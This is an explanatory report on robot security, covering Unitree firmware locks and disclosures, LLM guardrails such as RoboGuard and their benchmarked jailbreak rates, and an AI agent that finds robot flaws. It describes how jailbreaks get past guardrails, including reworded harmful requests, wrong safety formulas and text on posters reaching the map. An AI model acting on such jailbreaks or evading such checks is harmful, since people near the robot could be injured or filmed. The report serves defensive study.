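Paying for programming access does not always give owners access to the robot's internal computer. The University of Southampton's *ROS2 Control* describes a Go2 with an added Nvidia computer that researchers can log in to. Unitree had locked the internal computer and did not give the university the password when asked. Researchers there can write programs that move the robot, but they cannot easily check what the internal computer is doing or whether somebody has broken into it.

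A security patch can also leave an owner with fewer ways to fix a fault. One university laboratory's notes, *Current State*, describe a G1 whose movement computer starts but sends no data. The robot's Wi-Fi is partly broken, its remote login is closed and firmware 1.4.5 has blocked the unlock. Logging in would have let the laboratory look for the cause, though it might not have fixed the robot.

More open hardware makes such faults manageable. When the Raspberry Pi in a Unitree robot failed at Carnegie Mellon in March 2023, a student team could reinstall its software from either a backup of the original or an image from Unitree. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reflash the robot* (2023) records the problem as fixed about three weeks later. Mechanical repair has its own limits. iFixit's *Unitree Go2 Is A Relatively Affordable Robot Dog. But Is It Repairable?* found the robot fairly modular, but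 iFixit had to write to Unitree to ask whether it could buy a spare leg and motor.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a signature does not stop anyone from reading the software. If Unitree published its updates signed but unencrypted, owners could inspect every file, and strangers could not forge an update. Attackers and competitors could read the files too, but Makris's tool already lets them do that, so Unitree would give up little secrecy.

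### Letting owners approve their own software

One way to let owners change the software is for the robot to accept a second public key, which the owner adds during setup. The robot would then install software signed by either the maker or the owner. A laboratory that owns a robot could keep its private key on a computer that never goes online, so that a student who borrows the robot cannot sign software for it.

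A laboratory that distrusts Unitree might prefer a stricter rule, under which every update needs both Unitree's signature and its own. Neither Unitree nor an intruder on its update server could then change the robot's software without the laboratory's approval. The laboratory would have to approve security fixes promptly, and if it lost its key, it could no longer update the robot.

A simpler option is a developer switch inside the robot's body that lets the owner turn off the signature check. Like a setup button, it works only for someone standing at the robot. Moving the switch should erase the robot's stored Wi-Fi passwords and keys, and every start should display a warning that altered software cannot hide. Developer mode on Google's Chromebooks similarly erases local data and displays a warning. The robot's maker could still require its own signature for the motor firmware and speed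 limits when the switch is on.

Boston Dynamics offers neither option on Spot. It holds all the signing keys, and the robot starts only software the company has approved. Customers can, however, install their own extensions on Site Hub, the company's server for managing the robots, which keeps the extensions separate from the signed system. Unitree's update format, as AHA! describes it, has no real signature to which an owner's key could be added. The Go2's USB connection works rather like a developer switch that is always on and gives no warning. Other robot makers may offer one or both designs. A Jackal owner may be able to set up owner-held keys without the maker's help, because the robot's main computer runs ordinary Ubuntu, which supports such keys on PCs with secure boot.

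Unitree's obstacle would be commercial rather than technical, because a switch that let any owner program a $1,600 Air would remove a good reason to buy an EDU. The company could instead charge for programming access and authorise individual robots once their owners have paid. That would keep the price difference and still let Unitree fix the flaws, though people who object to paying for access would presumably keep looking for new ones.

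## Checks between the language model and the motors

Signed firmware would verify that a robot runs the maker's software, but that software would still carry out any command the language model sends. A guardrail checks the model's plan before the robot moves. The best-documented guardrail for a small research robot is RoboGuard, which cut the success rate of RoboPAIR's jailbreaks from 92 per cent to about 2 per cent in its developers' simulations. Other researchers have since obtained less favourable results.

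### What a chatbot filter misses

Companies that run chatbots often use a second, smaller model to classify each message as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared one such filter, Llama Guard 3 Vision, with guardrails made for robots. The team ran 300 unsafe instructions through five kinds of jailbreak in a household simulator, with GPT-4o as the planner. The table gives the share of attacks that ended in the intended harm, such as a fire. The "reworded" column covers only the jailbreak that makes a harmful request sound innocent.

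| Guardrail | What it checks | Harm, all attacks | Harm, reworded | Time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 48% | 32% | None |
| Llama Guard, text only | The instruction | 20% | 25% | Under 1 s |
| RoboGuard | The plan | 24% | 16% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | Each action, by fixed rules | 36% | 23% | Almost none |
| MADRA | The instruction, by a debate between models | 13% | 10% | 9.7 s |
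| RoboSafe | Each action, with a model's help | 6% | 4% | 22.8 s |

Overall, the chatbot filter did slightly better than RoboGuard, so such filters have some use on robots. But it worked well mainly against prompts that still contained suspicious words. It let 67 per cent of the reworded requests through and reduced the harm from them only from 32 to 25 per cent. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was also most vulnerable to rewording.

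Adding a picture from the robot's camera to the filter's input raised the share of attacks it missed from 40 to 54 per cent, perhaps because the ordinary household objects in the picture made the request look harmless.

RoboSafe, which had the 6 per cent result, also blocked 91 per cent of the safe instructions, and the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell from 65 to 11 per cent.

To check an order such as "wait at the east door", a guardrail needs the robot's plan, a map that identifies the east door as an emergency exit, the locations of people, and rules about what the robot must not do.

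### How RoboGuard turns rules into logic

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* describes RoboGuard, a two-stage check. Before the robot starts, its operator gives RoboGuard a list of the robot's functions and some general rules. The developers used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves, its mapping software sends RoboGuard an updated map of regions, objects and the connections between them.

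In the first stage, a language model applies each rule to the current map. The developers call this the root-of-trust model and used GPT-4o for it. It never receives the user's order, so jailbreak wording cannot reach it directly. If the map shows a person at the loading dock, the model might require the robot to stay away because driving there could cause a collision.

The model writes this conclusion in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events. G means "always", F means "eventually", ! means "not" and → means "implies". The rule about the dock becomes G(!goto(dock)), so no step of the plan may send the robot there. To prevent the robot from blocking an exit, the model can write G(goto(exit) → F(!goto(exit))), which lets the robot visit an exit only if it later moves on. RoboGuard joins all the statements with "and" (∧) into one formula, φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ …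 ∧ φₙ.

The second stage uses ordinary software, not a language model. The software converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and feeds in the plan's actions one at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the plan satisfies the formula and the robot may carry it out. The developers prove that this stage always enforces the formula, but not that the formula is right.

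They describe repairing an unsafe plan as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm rejects the whole plan and returns the safety formula in its place. The robot's next plan must satisfy that formula. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the planner tried again after a violation.

### A keep-out zone, worked through

Suppose a Jackal's map contains a corridor, a laser room and a storeroom. A user orders the robot to look at the laser, and the planner proposes goto(corridor), goto(laser_room), inspect(laser). From the rule about hazardous areas, the root-of-trust model should write:

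G(!goto(laser_room)) ∧ G(!map_region(laser_room)) ∧ G(!inspect(laser))

It needs all three parts because the tested Jackal's functions for exploring a region and inspecting an object also drive the robot to that region or object.

| Step of the plan | State of the automaton |
|---|---|
| Start | Safe |
| goto(corridor) | Safe |
| goto(laser_room) | Violated |
| inspect(laser) | Violated |

The plan ends in the violated state, so RoboGuard rejects it. If the model had left out the third part of the formula, a plan with only inspect(laser) would have passed and taken the robot into the room.

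A correct formula can still let the robot enter a forbidden room, because the goto function finds the shortest route by itself. If that route to the storeroom runs through the laser room, goto(storeroom) will take the robot through it. The command still satisfies the formula because it doesn't include a forbidden place. The navigation software must therefore also treat the laser room as closed.

The map must also identify the hazard. RoboGuard's instructions tell the model not to infer much from a generic region name such as "ground_1", so RoboGuard would probably not protect a laser room with that name and no recognisable equipment.

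### The developers' results

The developers used the seven kinds of harmful task from the RoboPAIR study. They wrote ten versions of each and tried each version on three kinds of simulated map, for 210 trials per attack. The planner was GPT-4o.

| Attack | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
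| RoboPAIR, told whether each plan passed | Not applicable | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, also given the map | Not applicable | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, also given the rules and formulas | Not applicable | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, given all of this | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The last four attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker adjusts each prompt to the guardrail's response. The paper's headline figure of under 3 per cent does not cover the two best-informed attackers. Even so, an attack success rate of 5.2 per cent is much lower than the planner's rate of nine in ten.

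On a real Jackal robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful prompts when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. With only 35 trials, the attack's true success rate against RoboGuard could be as high as 10 per cent. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks, such as finding a place to sit.

In one test on the Jackal, the order was to find a person and collide with them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard generated a new formula and blocked the approach. This works only if the software detects the person before the robot reaches them.

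In one set of simulated office buildings, attacks succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time when the root-of-trust model reasoned step by step and 12.8 per cent of the time when it did not. The rate without reasoning rose to 25.7 per cent when the developers also made the model's answers more random.

Each check took one call to the model and about 4,300 tokens (pieces of text). The adaptive attackers needed 15 calls and 20,000 to 53,000 tokens to produce a prompt. The developers see this difference as a burden on attackers, but an attacker can reuse a prompt that works, while the laboratory must keep running checks for as long as the robot operates.

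### Other researchers' results

In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) repeated the RoboPAIR attack on 70 of RoboGuard's harmful tasks. Four attacks (5.7 per cent) succeeded, compared with the original 2.3 per cent, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. An adaptive attacker who could see RoboGuard's formulas succeeded 7 times out of 70.

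Every harmful plan that passed did so because the root-of-trust model had written a wrong formula, which the second stage then enforced correctly. In one case, the formula forbade the robot to switch off an oven, although leaving it on with its door open was a fire hazard. In another, the attacker wanted the robot to unplug a carbon monoxide detector and put it in a closet. The formula forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and required the robot to leave it on the closet shelf.

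Taheri and colleagues' alternative, RuleGraph, splits an order into parts, discards the harmful ones and checks the remaining plan against each relevant rule separately. No attack succeeded against it in the same tests. On 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed safe and harmful parts, RuleGraph handled 84 per cent correctly and RoboGuard 16 per cent. RoboGuard scored low partly because it accepts or rejects a whole plan, while these tests required the robot to finish the safe part. RuleGraph has had no comparable independent test.

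Yeke and colleagues tested RoboGuard and a Google safety prompt on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. The prompt adds written rules to the model's instructions. The rates below pool their results for six sets of pictures.

| Attack | No defence | Google's safety prompt | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villain role-play | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| Demand for a structured plan | 9% | 2% | 9% |
| Harm reworded as innocent steps | 75% | 72% | 75% |
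| RoboPAIR | 56% | 53% | 36% |

RoboGuard made no difference to the results for the reworded requests. One reason may be that it checks a plan made of robot functions, and words such as "violently" were sometimes dropped when the instruction was turned into a plan. If the function for handing over a cup has no setting for force, a gentle handover and a violent one look identical in the plan.

These results do not refute the Jackal tests, because Yeke and colleagues gave the model single pictures, many of them of robot arms or roads, and had to supply the map that RoboGuard expects. A laboratory with a well-mapped building and a short list of functions is closer to the conditions RoboGuard was designed for. But on a Go2 with a newer model and a hastily built map, attacks may succeed far more than 2 per cent of the time.

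### Google DeepMind's rules and tests

The safety prompt is part of a broader effort at Google DeepMind to make robot models follow written rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces methods for generating "constitutions", or lists of plain-language rules for robots, and ASIMOV, a benchmark for testing how well models judge safety. It also describes an automatic way to improve the rules, in which a language model generates a situation where a rule gives the wrong answer, then rewrites the rule to cover it. This tends to make the rules more general.

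A second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests whether models recognise risks of injury, respect the physical limits of a particular robot, and identify the last moment in a video when someone could have prevented an accident (*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025)). In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model must point to the objects it may lift, given that each arm can carry 10 kg and both together can carry 20 kg. *ARC* (2026) reports that no major model kept its rate of constraint violations below 30 per cent, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all since superseded.

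Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the benchmark tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the reasoning model halted a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

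Google does not present this ability as a substitute for conventional safety equipment. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar stopping feature in the previous generation as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the newer release, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work. These warnings are reasonable because a model can also make mistakes about when to stop.

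### Calculating where the robot could go

Collisions are the easiest harm to prevent without a language model, because avoiding them is mostly a geometry problem. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o choose a robot's speed and turning rate directly, then checked each short plan before the robot carried it out.

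The robot's next state is modeled as f(x, u) + w, where x is its current position and direction, u is the command and w is an unpredictable error. The reachable set contains every state that could result, given the known limits on x and w. The software calculates this set for each step of the plan and checks whether it overlaps an obstacle.

Suppose a robot on a straight track estimates its position to within 0.05 m and plans to drive at 0.5 m/s for three seconds, but its true speed may be 0.1 m/s higher or lower. Its reachable set after three seconds runs from 1.15 to 1.85 m ahead. The plan fails because this range includes a box at 1.7 m, even though the robot's expected position is 1.5 m. If the robot slows to 0.3 m/s for the last second, the set ends at 1.65 m, short of the box.

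Hafez and colleagues' software makes this kind of adjustment automatically. If it cannot find a safe version in time, the robot follows its last safe plan, which ends in a stop. The software calculates the sets from 600 recorded steps of driving in an empty space, so it does not need an exact model of the robot. It makes the sets large enough to allow for noise and gaps in the data, but data from a dry floor might not cover a wet one.

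The plan must also leave room to brake. The stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 2 m/s²:

d = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 m

A robot at this speed must start reacting while the obstacle is at least 0.86 m away. At 3 m/s, the distance is 2.85 m.

Language models are also too slow to be the last check before a collision. RoboGuard added 7.6 seconds per task in Wang and colleagues' tests, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would cover 11 m in that time. Hafez and colleagues' calculation took 0.04 s with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 s with five obstacles and a ten-step plan.

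The method had no reported collisions in tests on a simulated TurtleBot3 and a real JetRacer, a small model car. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still and that the robot senses all of them at once. In the car test, ten cameras around the room tracked the vehicle far more precisely than a Go2's own sensors could.

The robot in the example takes 0.95 s to stop, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 1.33 m in that time. The robot would therefore have to start reacting when the person was about 2.2 m away. Reachability methods can handle moving people if they also calculate where each person could go, but the sets of possible positions grow quickly, and the robot may stop more often than its users will accept.

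Hafez and colleagues did not test their check against jailbreaks, but it should work just as well there because it examines only the robot's movement, not the purpose. It would therefore also let a robot deliver a bomb, as long as the robot touched nothing on the way.

### When the map is wrong

Both methods depend on accurate information about the surroundings. If the mapping software misses a person behind a glass door, RoboGuard generates no formula to protect them, and the reachability check treats the space as empty. An attacker could cause the same failure by using false laser readings, like those in Dorzhiev's simulation, to make an occupied space look clear.

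RoboGuard's protection against jailbreaks may also have a gap here. The root-of-trust model does not receive the user's words, but it receives the map. The Jackal's inspect function queries a vision-language model about an object and can add the answer to the map, so words on a poster might reach the root-of-trust model that way. RoboGuard's developers acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause failures and that preventing this requires separate safeguards for perception.

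### Filming and other harm without a collision

Limits on speed and contact don't stop a robot from standing still and recording a private conversation. RoboGuard can address this through its privacy rule, and covert surveillance was one of the seven tasks in its tests. But its formulas refer to the objects the robot inspects, while the inspect function also accepts a question in free text. A formula that forbids inspecting a person would probably still let the robot inspect a plant beside them and ask who is sitting next to it.

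In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) propose a second check, alongside the safety check, on whether the user authorised an action. The operator signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times. If the mission does not include recording, the robot may not record. AuthGuard-R also tracks where each piece of information came from, so a sign showing a new delivery address cannot change the address in the mission, however the sign is worded.

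In 240 attack trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B followed the attacker's change of mission 109 times. AuthGuard-R, which compares each action with a signed mission, rejected all 109 resulting actions. The attacks asked for things outside that mission, so they were relatively easy to detect, and the tests used no robot or simulator. The harder problem is writing a narrow enough mission. A mission that permits photographs of "the laboratory" would also permit photographs of the people working there.

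Fixed limits of this kind catch commands that models fail to refuse. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes 110 simulated trials in which users tried to send a drone outside a permitted area. The language model declined 48 of the commands, and a server that checked positions blocked the other 62. The article also describes LEASH, which checks the task and each proposed action, then checks again just before a gripper opens or the robot pours something. Repeated checks could help with the models in Sun and colleagues' study, which rarely refused once a task had begun.

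### Limits the main computer cannot change

All these checks fail if an attacker controls the computer that enforces them. Someone who gains root access through the Bluetooth setup channel can delete the guardrail, rewrite its rules or send commands straight to the motors. Running the guardrail on a laptop does not help if the robot's own computer can still send unchecked commands to the motors.

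Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends pairing the model with safety-critical low-level controllers made for the particular robot. Such a controller protects against the model's mistakes. To protect against an intruder as well, it needs its own processor and firmware that the main computer cannot rewrite, and every motor command must pass through it.

Such a controller could be simple. It could cap the robot's speed and stop the robot when the controller's own distance sensor detects something close or when the main computer stops sending signals. A program that compares a few numbers with fixed limits is short enough for engineers to check thoroughly, unlike a language model or a full Linux system.

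The Jackal already has a microcontroller between its Ubuntu computer and its motors, which would be a natural place for a speed cap. At 0.5 m/s, a 17 kg Jackal stops in 0.16 m, assuming the same delay and braking as before. It has about 2 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, compared with 34 joules at its top speed.

A Go2 is harder to limit because its main computer calculates the robot's balance and commands its twelve joints. An intruder who controls the joints directly can bypass a controller that only caps speed commands. Limiting the speed of the joints would slow the robot but could also make it fall, since a quadruped that stumbles has to swing a leg quickly to catch itself. Running the balancing program on the protected controller would probably be better. That controller would accept only slow walking commands and could lower the robot safely by itself. Unitree would have to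 redesign the robot, however, and researchers who study walking would still want to command the joints directly.

Protection against filming has to be separate, because a speed cap has no effect on a camera. A physical shutter would block the view whatever software was running. An indicator light wired to the camera's power supply would at least show people nearby that the camera was on. None of this hardware can detect an emergency exit, so a hijacked robot could still approach one at walking pace and stop in front of it.

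## How makers have responded and how they compare

Only the maker can properly repair a flaw in a robot's setup service, cloud accounts or update system. A laboratory's exposure therefore depends partly on whether the maker responds to reports of flaws and whether its repairs work. Unitree has the longest public record of handling such reports of any quadruped maker. Its early responses were poor but have improved considerably, though researchers have publicly checked only a few of its repairs.

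### Unanswered messages in 2025

When Makris and Finisterre reported the Go1's remote-access tunnel in March 2025, Unitree reacted within two days, but it only had to cancel a key. Fixing UniPwn required new firmware for several models, and this time the reports achieved nothing. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025) says the finders began contacting the company on 14 May through LinkedIn, GitHub and numerous email addresses. Unitree discussed a possible bug bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw) but took two weeks to set up an email address for security reports. It stopped replying in July, according to IEEE Spectrum.

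The researchers published the attack on 20 September, while the flaws were still in the firmware. They had waited 129 days since their first message, longer than the 90 or so that security researchers commonly give a maker. But Makris had already posted the shared Bluetooth key in July, which gave attackers a head start. He says the researchers also tried to warn Nottinghamshire Police, who were testing a Go2, and that the force ignored them.

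On 29 September Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would release them soon. In the passage that IEEE Spectrum quotes, Unitree named no flaws or firmware versions, so an owner could not tell from it which update would stop UniPwn. Indirect evidence suggests that later firmware stopped it. The list of versions known to be vulnerable ends at 1.1.8 on the Go2, Laflamme and Peng installed the older 1.1.7 to use UniPwn, and one university found that G1 firmware 1.4.5 blocked the unlock.

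Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree had ignored earlier reports too, "as other manufacturers do". The security company IOActive reported flaws to six robot makers in 2017. Four responded, and two of those promised fixes but never delivered them, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). One flaw was patched more than a year later.

### Faster replies and slower repairs

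Laflamme and Peng had a much better experience with Unitree a month after the September statement. They emailed the company on 29 October 2025 and got a reply the next day. By 18 November its security team had reproduced both of the Go2 flaws they reported. On 19 November Unitree opened a response centre, a website with an official procedure for reporting flaws.

On 6 November, a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted Laflamme and Peng's unpublished report on X, although they had given the link only to Unitree. They do not know how it got out. The researcher removed the post when they asked, but by then technical details of an unpatched attack had been public for about a day. Laflamme and Peng believe the researcher made an honest mistake.

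Unitree took longer to fix the flaws than to reply. Laflamme and Peng sent evidence of the second flaw, in the app's saved programs, on 3 November 2025. Unitree released a patch in firmware 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026, 113 days later and four days after the two researchers told the company their publication date. Unitree had already mentioned a fix in December, but Laflamme's entry for that conversation lists the same flaw as both fixed and still in progress, so it probably gives the wrong flaw number in one place.

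The G1 flaws behind UniBLEed followed a similar course in 2026. In May, Laflamme discovered that Unitree's cloud lacked an ownership check. Unitree added one between 1 July and 6 August, and Paganini reports that it then paid him $5,000, made up of $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the flaw in the chatbot service. Modern Robotics & A.I. puts his total at $6,700 without explaining the difference. Either sum is modest for about three months' work on a robot that costs around $20,000. Firmware 1.5.5.0, which reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, came out on 1 September, five days after Laflamme published.

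Laflamme writes that Unitree's staff "always responded promptly and respected our work", though he found them badly overstretched and thinks the company needs more people working on security. After the G1 disclosure, he described the collaboration as close to ideal. Makris's complaints are consistent with this account, because he had given up before the response centre opened. Laflamme's praise is also mainly for how Unitree handles reports, so it is weaker evidence about how many flaws the next robot will ship with.

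### Which repairs somebody has checked

A maker can announce a fix that does not work, or that stops one version of an attack but not another. The best public check is for the person who found the flaw to try the attack again.

| Date | Repair | Robot | Finder's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| By October 2025 | Firmware 1.1.11 hides DDS topics | Go2, consumer editions | The original attack failed |
| February 2026 | Firmware 1.1.13 addresses altered programs | Go2 | None reported |
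| July 2026 | Cloud checks who owns the robot | G1 | Laflamme confirms it stops his method |
| September 2026 | Firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks UniBLEed | G1 | Not checked |
| October 2026 | Firmware 1.1.11.5 corrects a chatbot flaw | Go2 | None reported |

The two repairs that were checked and found to work both blocked the attacker's route to a flaw without fixing the flaw itself, so Laflamme and Peng could reach the Go2's program service again through the phone app. Owners largely have to trust that the later firmware repairs work.

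When BT6 presented its Go2 attacks in August 2026, it said it had found ways around some of Unitree's earlier fixes. No other group appears to have confirmed this publicly. If BT6 is right, a robot with current firmware could still be vulnerable to an attack that its owner believes Unitree has fixed.

Unitree seems to be best at fixing mistakes that it can correct on its own servers or in a single program. Deeper weaknesses have lasted longer. There is no public report that its robots now require signed updates, and Laflamme expects the open program service to remain on the EDU edition.

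### A critical flaw in the Go2's volume control

The newest of these repairs is for CVE-2026-115995, published on 24 October 2026. The function that sets the speaker volume in chat_go, the Go2's chatbot component, allows command injection through the volume value. UniPwn, made public 13 months earlier, exploited the same kind of mistake. One of Laflamme's G1 flaws was also in a component called chat_go, so the two robots probably share some of this code.

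Unitree confirmed the flaw, and upgrading to version 1.1.11.5 fixes it, according to OffSeq's *A security vulnerability has been detected in Unitree Robotics Unitree Go2* (2026). OffSeq, which tracks published flaws, lists a severity of 9.6 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the scoring rules and 9.4 under version 4.0. Both scores are higher than those for UniPwn or UniBLEed because the assessment assumes that the attacker needs no login and could be anywhere on the internet. A user must first take some action, which the published description does not specify. OffSeq records no use of the flaw in real attacks.

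The name of the affected file refers to GPT, so the robot's language model may be able to call the volume function. If the model also supplies the value, someone might be able to take over a Go2 with a spoken sentence, as Qu and colleagues did with a G1. This is a guess based on the file name, and a test on an unpatched robot would settle it.

The version numbers may confuse owners because the October fix, 1.1.11.5, has a lower number than the firmware Unitree released in February, 1.1.13. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists only versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 as affected. Unitree may be maintaining an older branch alongside the newer one. A higher version number does not necessarily mean that a robot has the fix, so a laboratory with 1.1.13 should ask Unitree whether its robot does.

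### Spot, ANYmal and the Jackal

Boston Dynamics signs its updates and checks Spot's software at startup, two protections that Unitree's robots most obviously lack. Sabouri adds that each Spot has its own cryptographic keys, while Unitree's quadrupeds have had credentials that worked across a whole fleet.

Sabouri compared the robots using public documents and disclosed flaws. The comparison shows what Boston Dynamics says it has built, but not how well its robots would withstand attacks by a determined team with physical access to one.

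There is even less public evidence on ANYmal, an inspection quadruped from the Swiss company ANYbotics. Sabouri describes it as a robot for industrial customers with enterprise security requirements. Such customers can refuse to buy until ANYbotics answers their questions, which gives the company a good reason to take security seriously, but a laboratory cannot infer from this which protections the robot has.

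Clearpath leaves much more to the owner. The Jackal comes with a published default login and an open control network, and Clearpath expects researchers to change the software. Much of that software comes from Ubuntu and the ROS project, which disclose flaws and release fixes. Jackal owners can install these fixes without waiting for Clearpath, while Go2 owners have to wait for Unitree to fix its services. A well-maintained Jackal could therefore be safer than a Go2, but one that nobody has updated since its ROS version lost support could easily be less safe.

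### The Vision 60

Expensive robots sold to professional customers can also lack basic protections. Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged quadruped from the American company Ghost Robotics. Researchers disclosed a first group of flaws in the robot in October 2025. The most serious was that its control messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated, so an attacker could imitate the operator's tablet. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) lists the severity of this flaw as 9.8 out of 10 for firmware 0.27.2. The others involved unprotected physical ports and login details stored in the controller app.

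Three more followed on 27 July 2026, in version 5.5.0 of the app. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) credits them to Charro García, Campazas Vega and Álvarez Aparicio.

| Identifier | What an attacker can do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | Open the robot's control page without a login, watch its cameras, drive it and send the emergency-stop command | 8.7 |
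| CVE-2026-12990 | Join the operator's session unnoticed with a modified app, see the video and partly control the robot | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control | 8.7 |

To exploit these flaws, an attacker has to be on the robot's own Wi-Fi or local network, so they do not expose the robot to the whole internet as the Go1's tunnel did. An attacker on that network faces very little resistance. The third flaw could be dangerous in the field, because an operator who sees the robot turn towards somebody may have no working control to stop it.

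INCIBE reported no solution for any of the three. The two groups of flaws are in different software, so the second disclosure does not show whether Ghost Robotics fixed the first group. But missing authentication was the main problem both times, which suggests that the company had not reviewed the rest of its control system after the 2025 report.

### Few known flaws, or few people looking

Unitree has more published flaws than any other maker discussed here, but this is poor evidence that its robots are the least secure. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. Laflamme and Peng, for example, split the cost of their Go2, which would be harder for two people to do with a $75,000 Spot.

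Comparing robots by their published flaws can be very misleading, because the count depends on what fraction of the flaws researchers have found. If a cheap robot had 40 flaws and researchers had found half of them, 20 would be on record. If an expensive robot had 60 flaws and researchers had found one in twenty, only 3 would be on record, and it would look much safer despite having more flaws. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many flaws any real robot has or what fraction researchers have found.

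Spot's locked software hinders attackers, but it can also hide mistakes because it makes the robot harder for outside researchers to examine. Sabouri found only a handful of studies that directly tested the security of quadrupeds, and the attacks he names among them were on robots from Unitree, Clearpath and Ghost Robotics. The lack of published attacks on ANYmal is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

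A buyer can learn more from how a maker designs its protections and handles reports than from the number of CVEs. Signed updates and keys unique to each robot limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. A company that has never published a security advisory may have excellent engineers, or it may have no procedure for receiving reports, so a buyer should ask whether it has one.

### A database with few confirmed repairs

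The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software on 2 December 2026. Its first analysis used data up to 16 November and included 255 records specific to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these results:

| Finding | Robot records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
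| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

In AI software, 90 per cent of flaws had a confirmed fix. Part of the gap between AI software and robots may exist because fixes to AI software are easier to confirm. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can look up the corrected code, while a robot's owner may have only the maker's word. Makers may therefore have fixed some of the 128 robot flaws without a confirmed fix, though the share still unfixed is probably high.

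The database counts flaws, not robots or attacks, so a popular robot that many researchers study can contribute dozens of records while an unstudied one contributes none. The figures describe published flaws reasonably well, but they do not mean that strangers could take over 65 per cent of robots.

The security company VicOne helped build the database. CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, describes the group's Robotic Hacking Village as the work of researchers at VicOne's laboratory. A security company benefits when customers worry about robots, so some care is warranted with the 81 records, which depend on the group's own judgement about physical harm. Others can check the remaining counts against public advisories.

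### An AI agent that looks for flaws

Robots at any price may soon get more security scrutiny, because AI can do some of the testing. In *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking Consumer Robots in the AI Era* (March 2026), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested three robots with CAI, an open-source agent that uses language models to look for security flaws. They gave it access to each robot and the product's name, but no technical documents. The agent searched for network and radio connections, tested them and wrote attacks. People guided it and intervened for safety reasons when a test reached the maker's cloud.

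| Robot | Flaws | Main exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow lawnmower | 9 | Root access without a login, and shared credentials that reached 267 robots |
| Hypershell X powered exoskeleton | 12 | Commands, including motor commands, from any Bluetooth device in range |
| HOBOT S7 Pro window cleaner | 17 | Commands and firmware data from any Bluetooth device in range |

The researchers themselves rated 30 of the 38 flaws high or critical. The lawnmower is the most relevant to a laboratory because it runs ROS 2 on Linux, as many wheeled research robots do. Its maker had used the same credentials in every unit and left a default administrator password on the message server, so the agent could reach the whole connected fleet from one lawnmower.

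The agent's tests took about 7 hours in total, compared with an estimated 33 hours for human experts. The paper's opening claim that this work would previously have taken "months of specialized security research" is hard to reconcile with that estimate. An outside team of humans examined the exoskeleton and got similar results in about 5 hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their timings were not controlled measurements. They also had no working attack for two of the exoskeleton flaws, and they observed one of the window cleaner's flaws only once.

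The study's larger claim is that attackers no longer need expert knowledge. The study does not test this, because its operators were security professionals who could recognise a promising result and stop a dangerous one. A better test would give the same agent to people with no security training. The claim is still plausible, particularly as models have improved since March. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that in December Anthropic's Claude found 11 of 21 known historical bugs when researchers simply pointed it at the code, and that it found new flaws in macOS and the Linux kernel.

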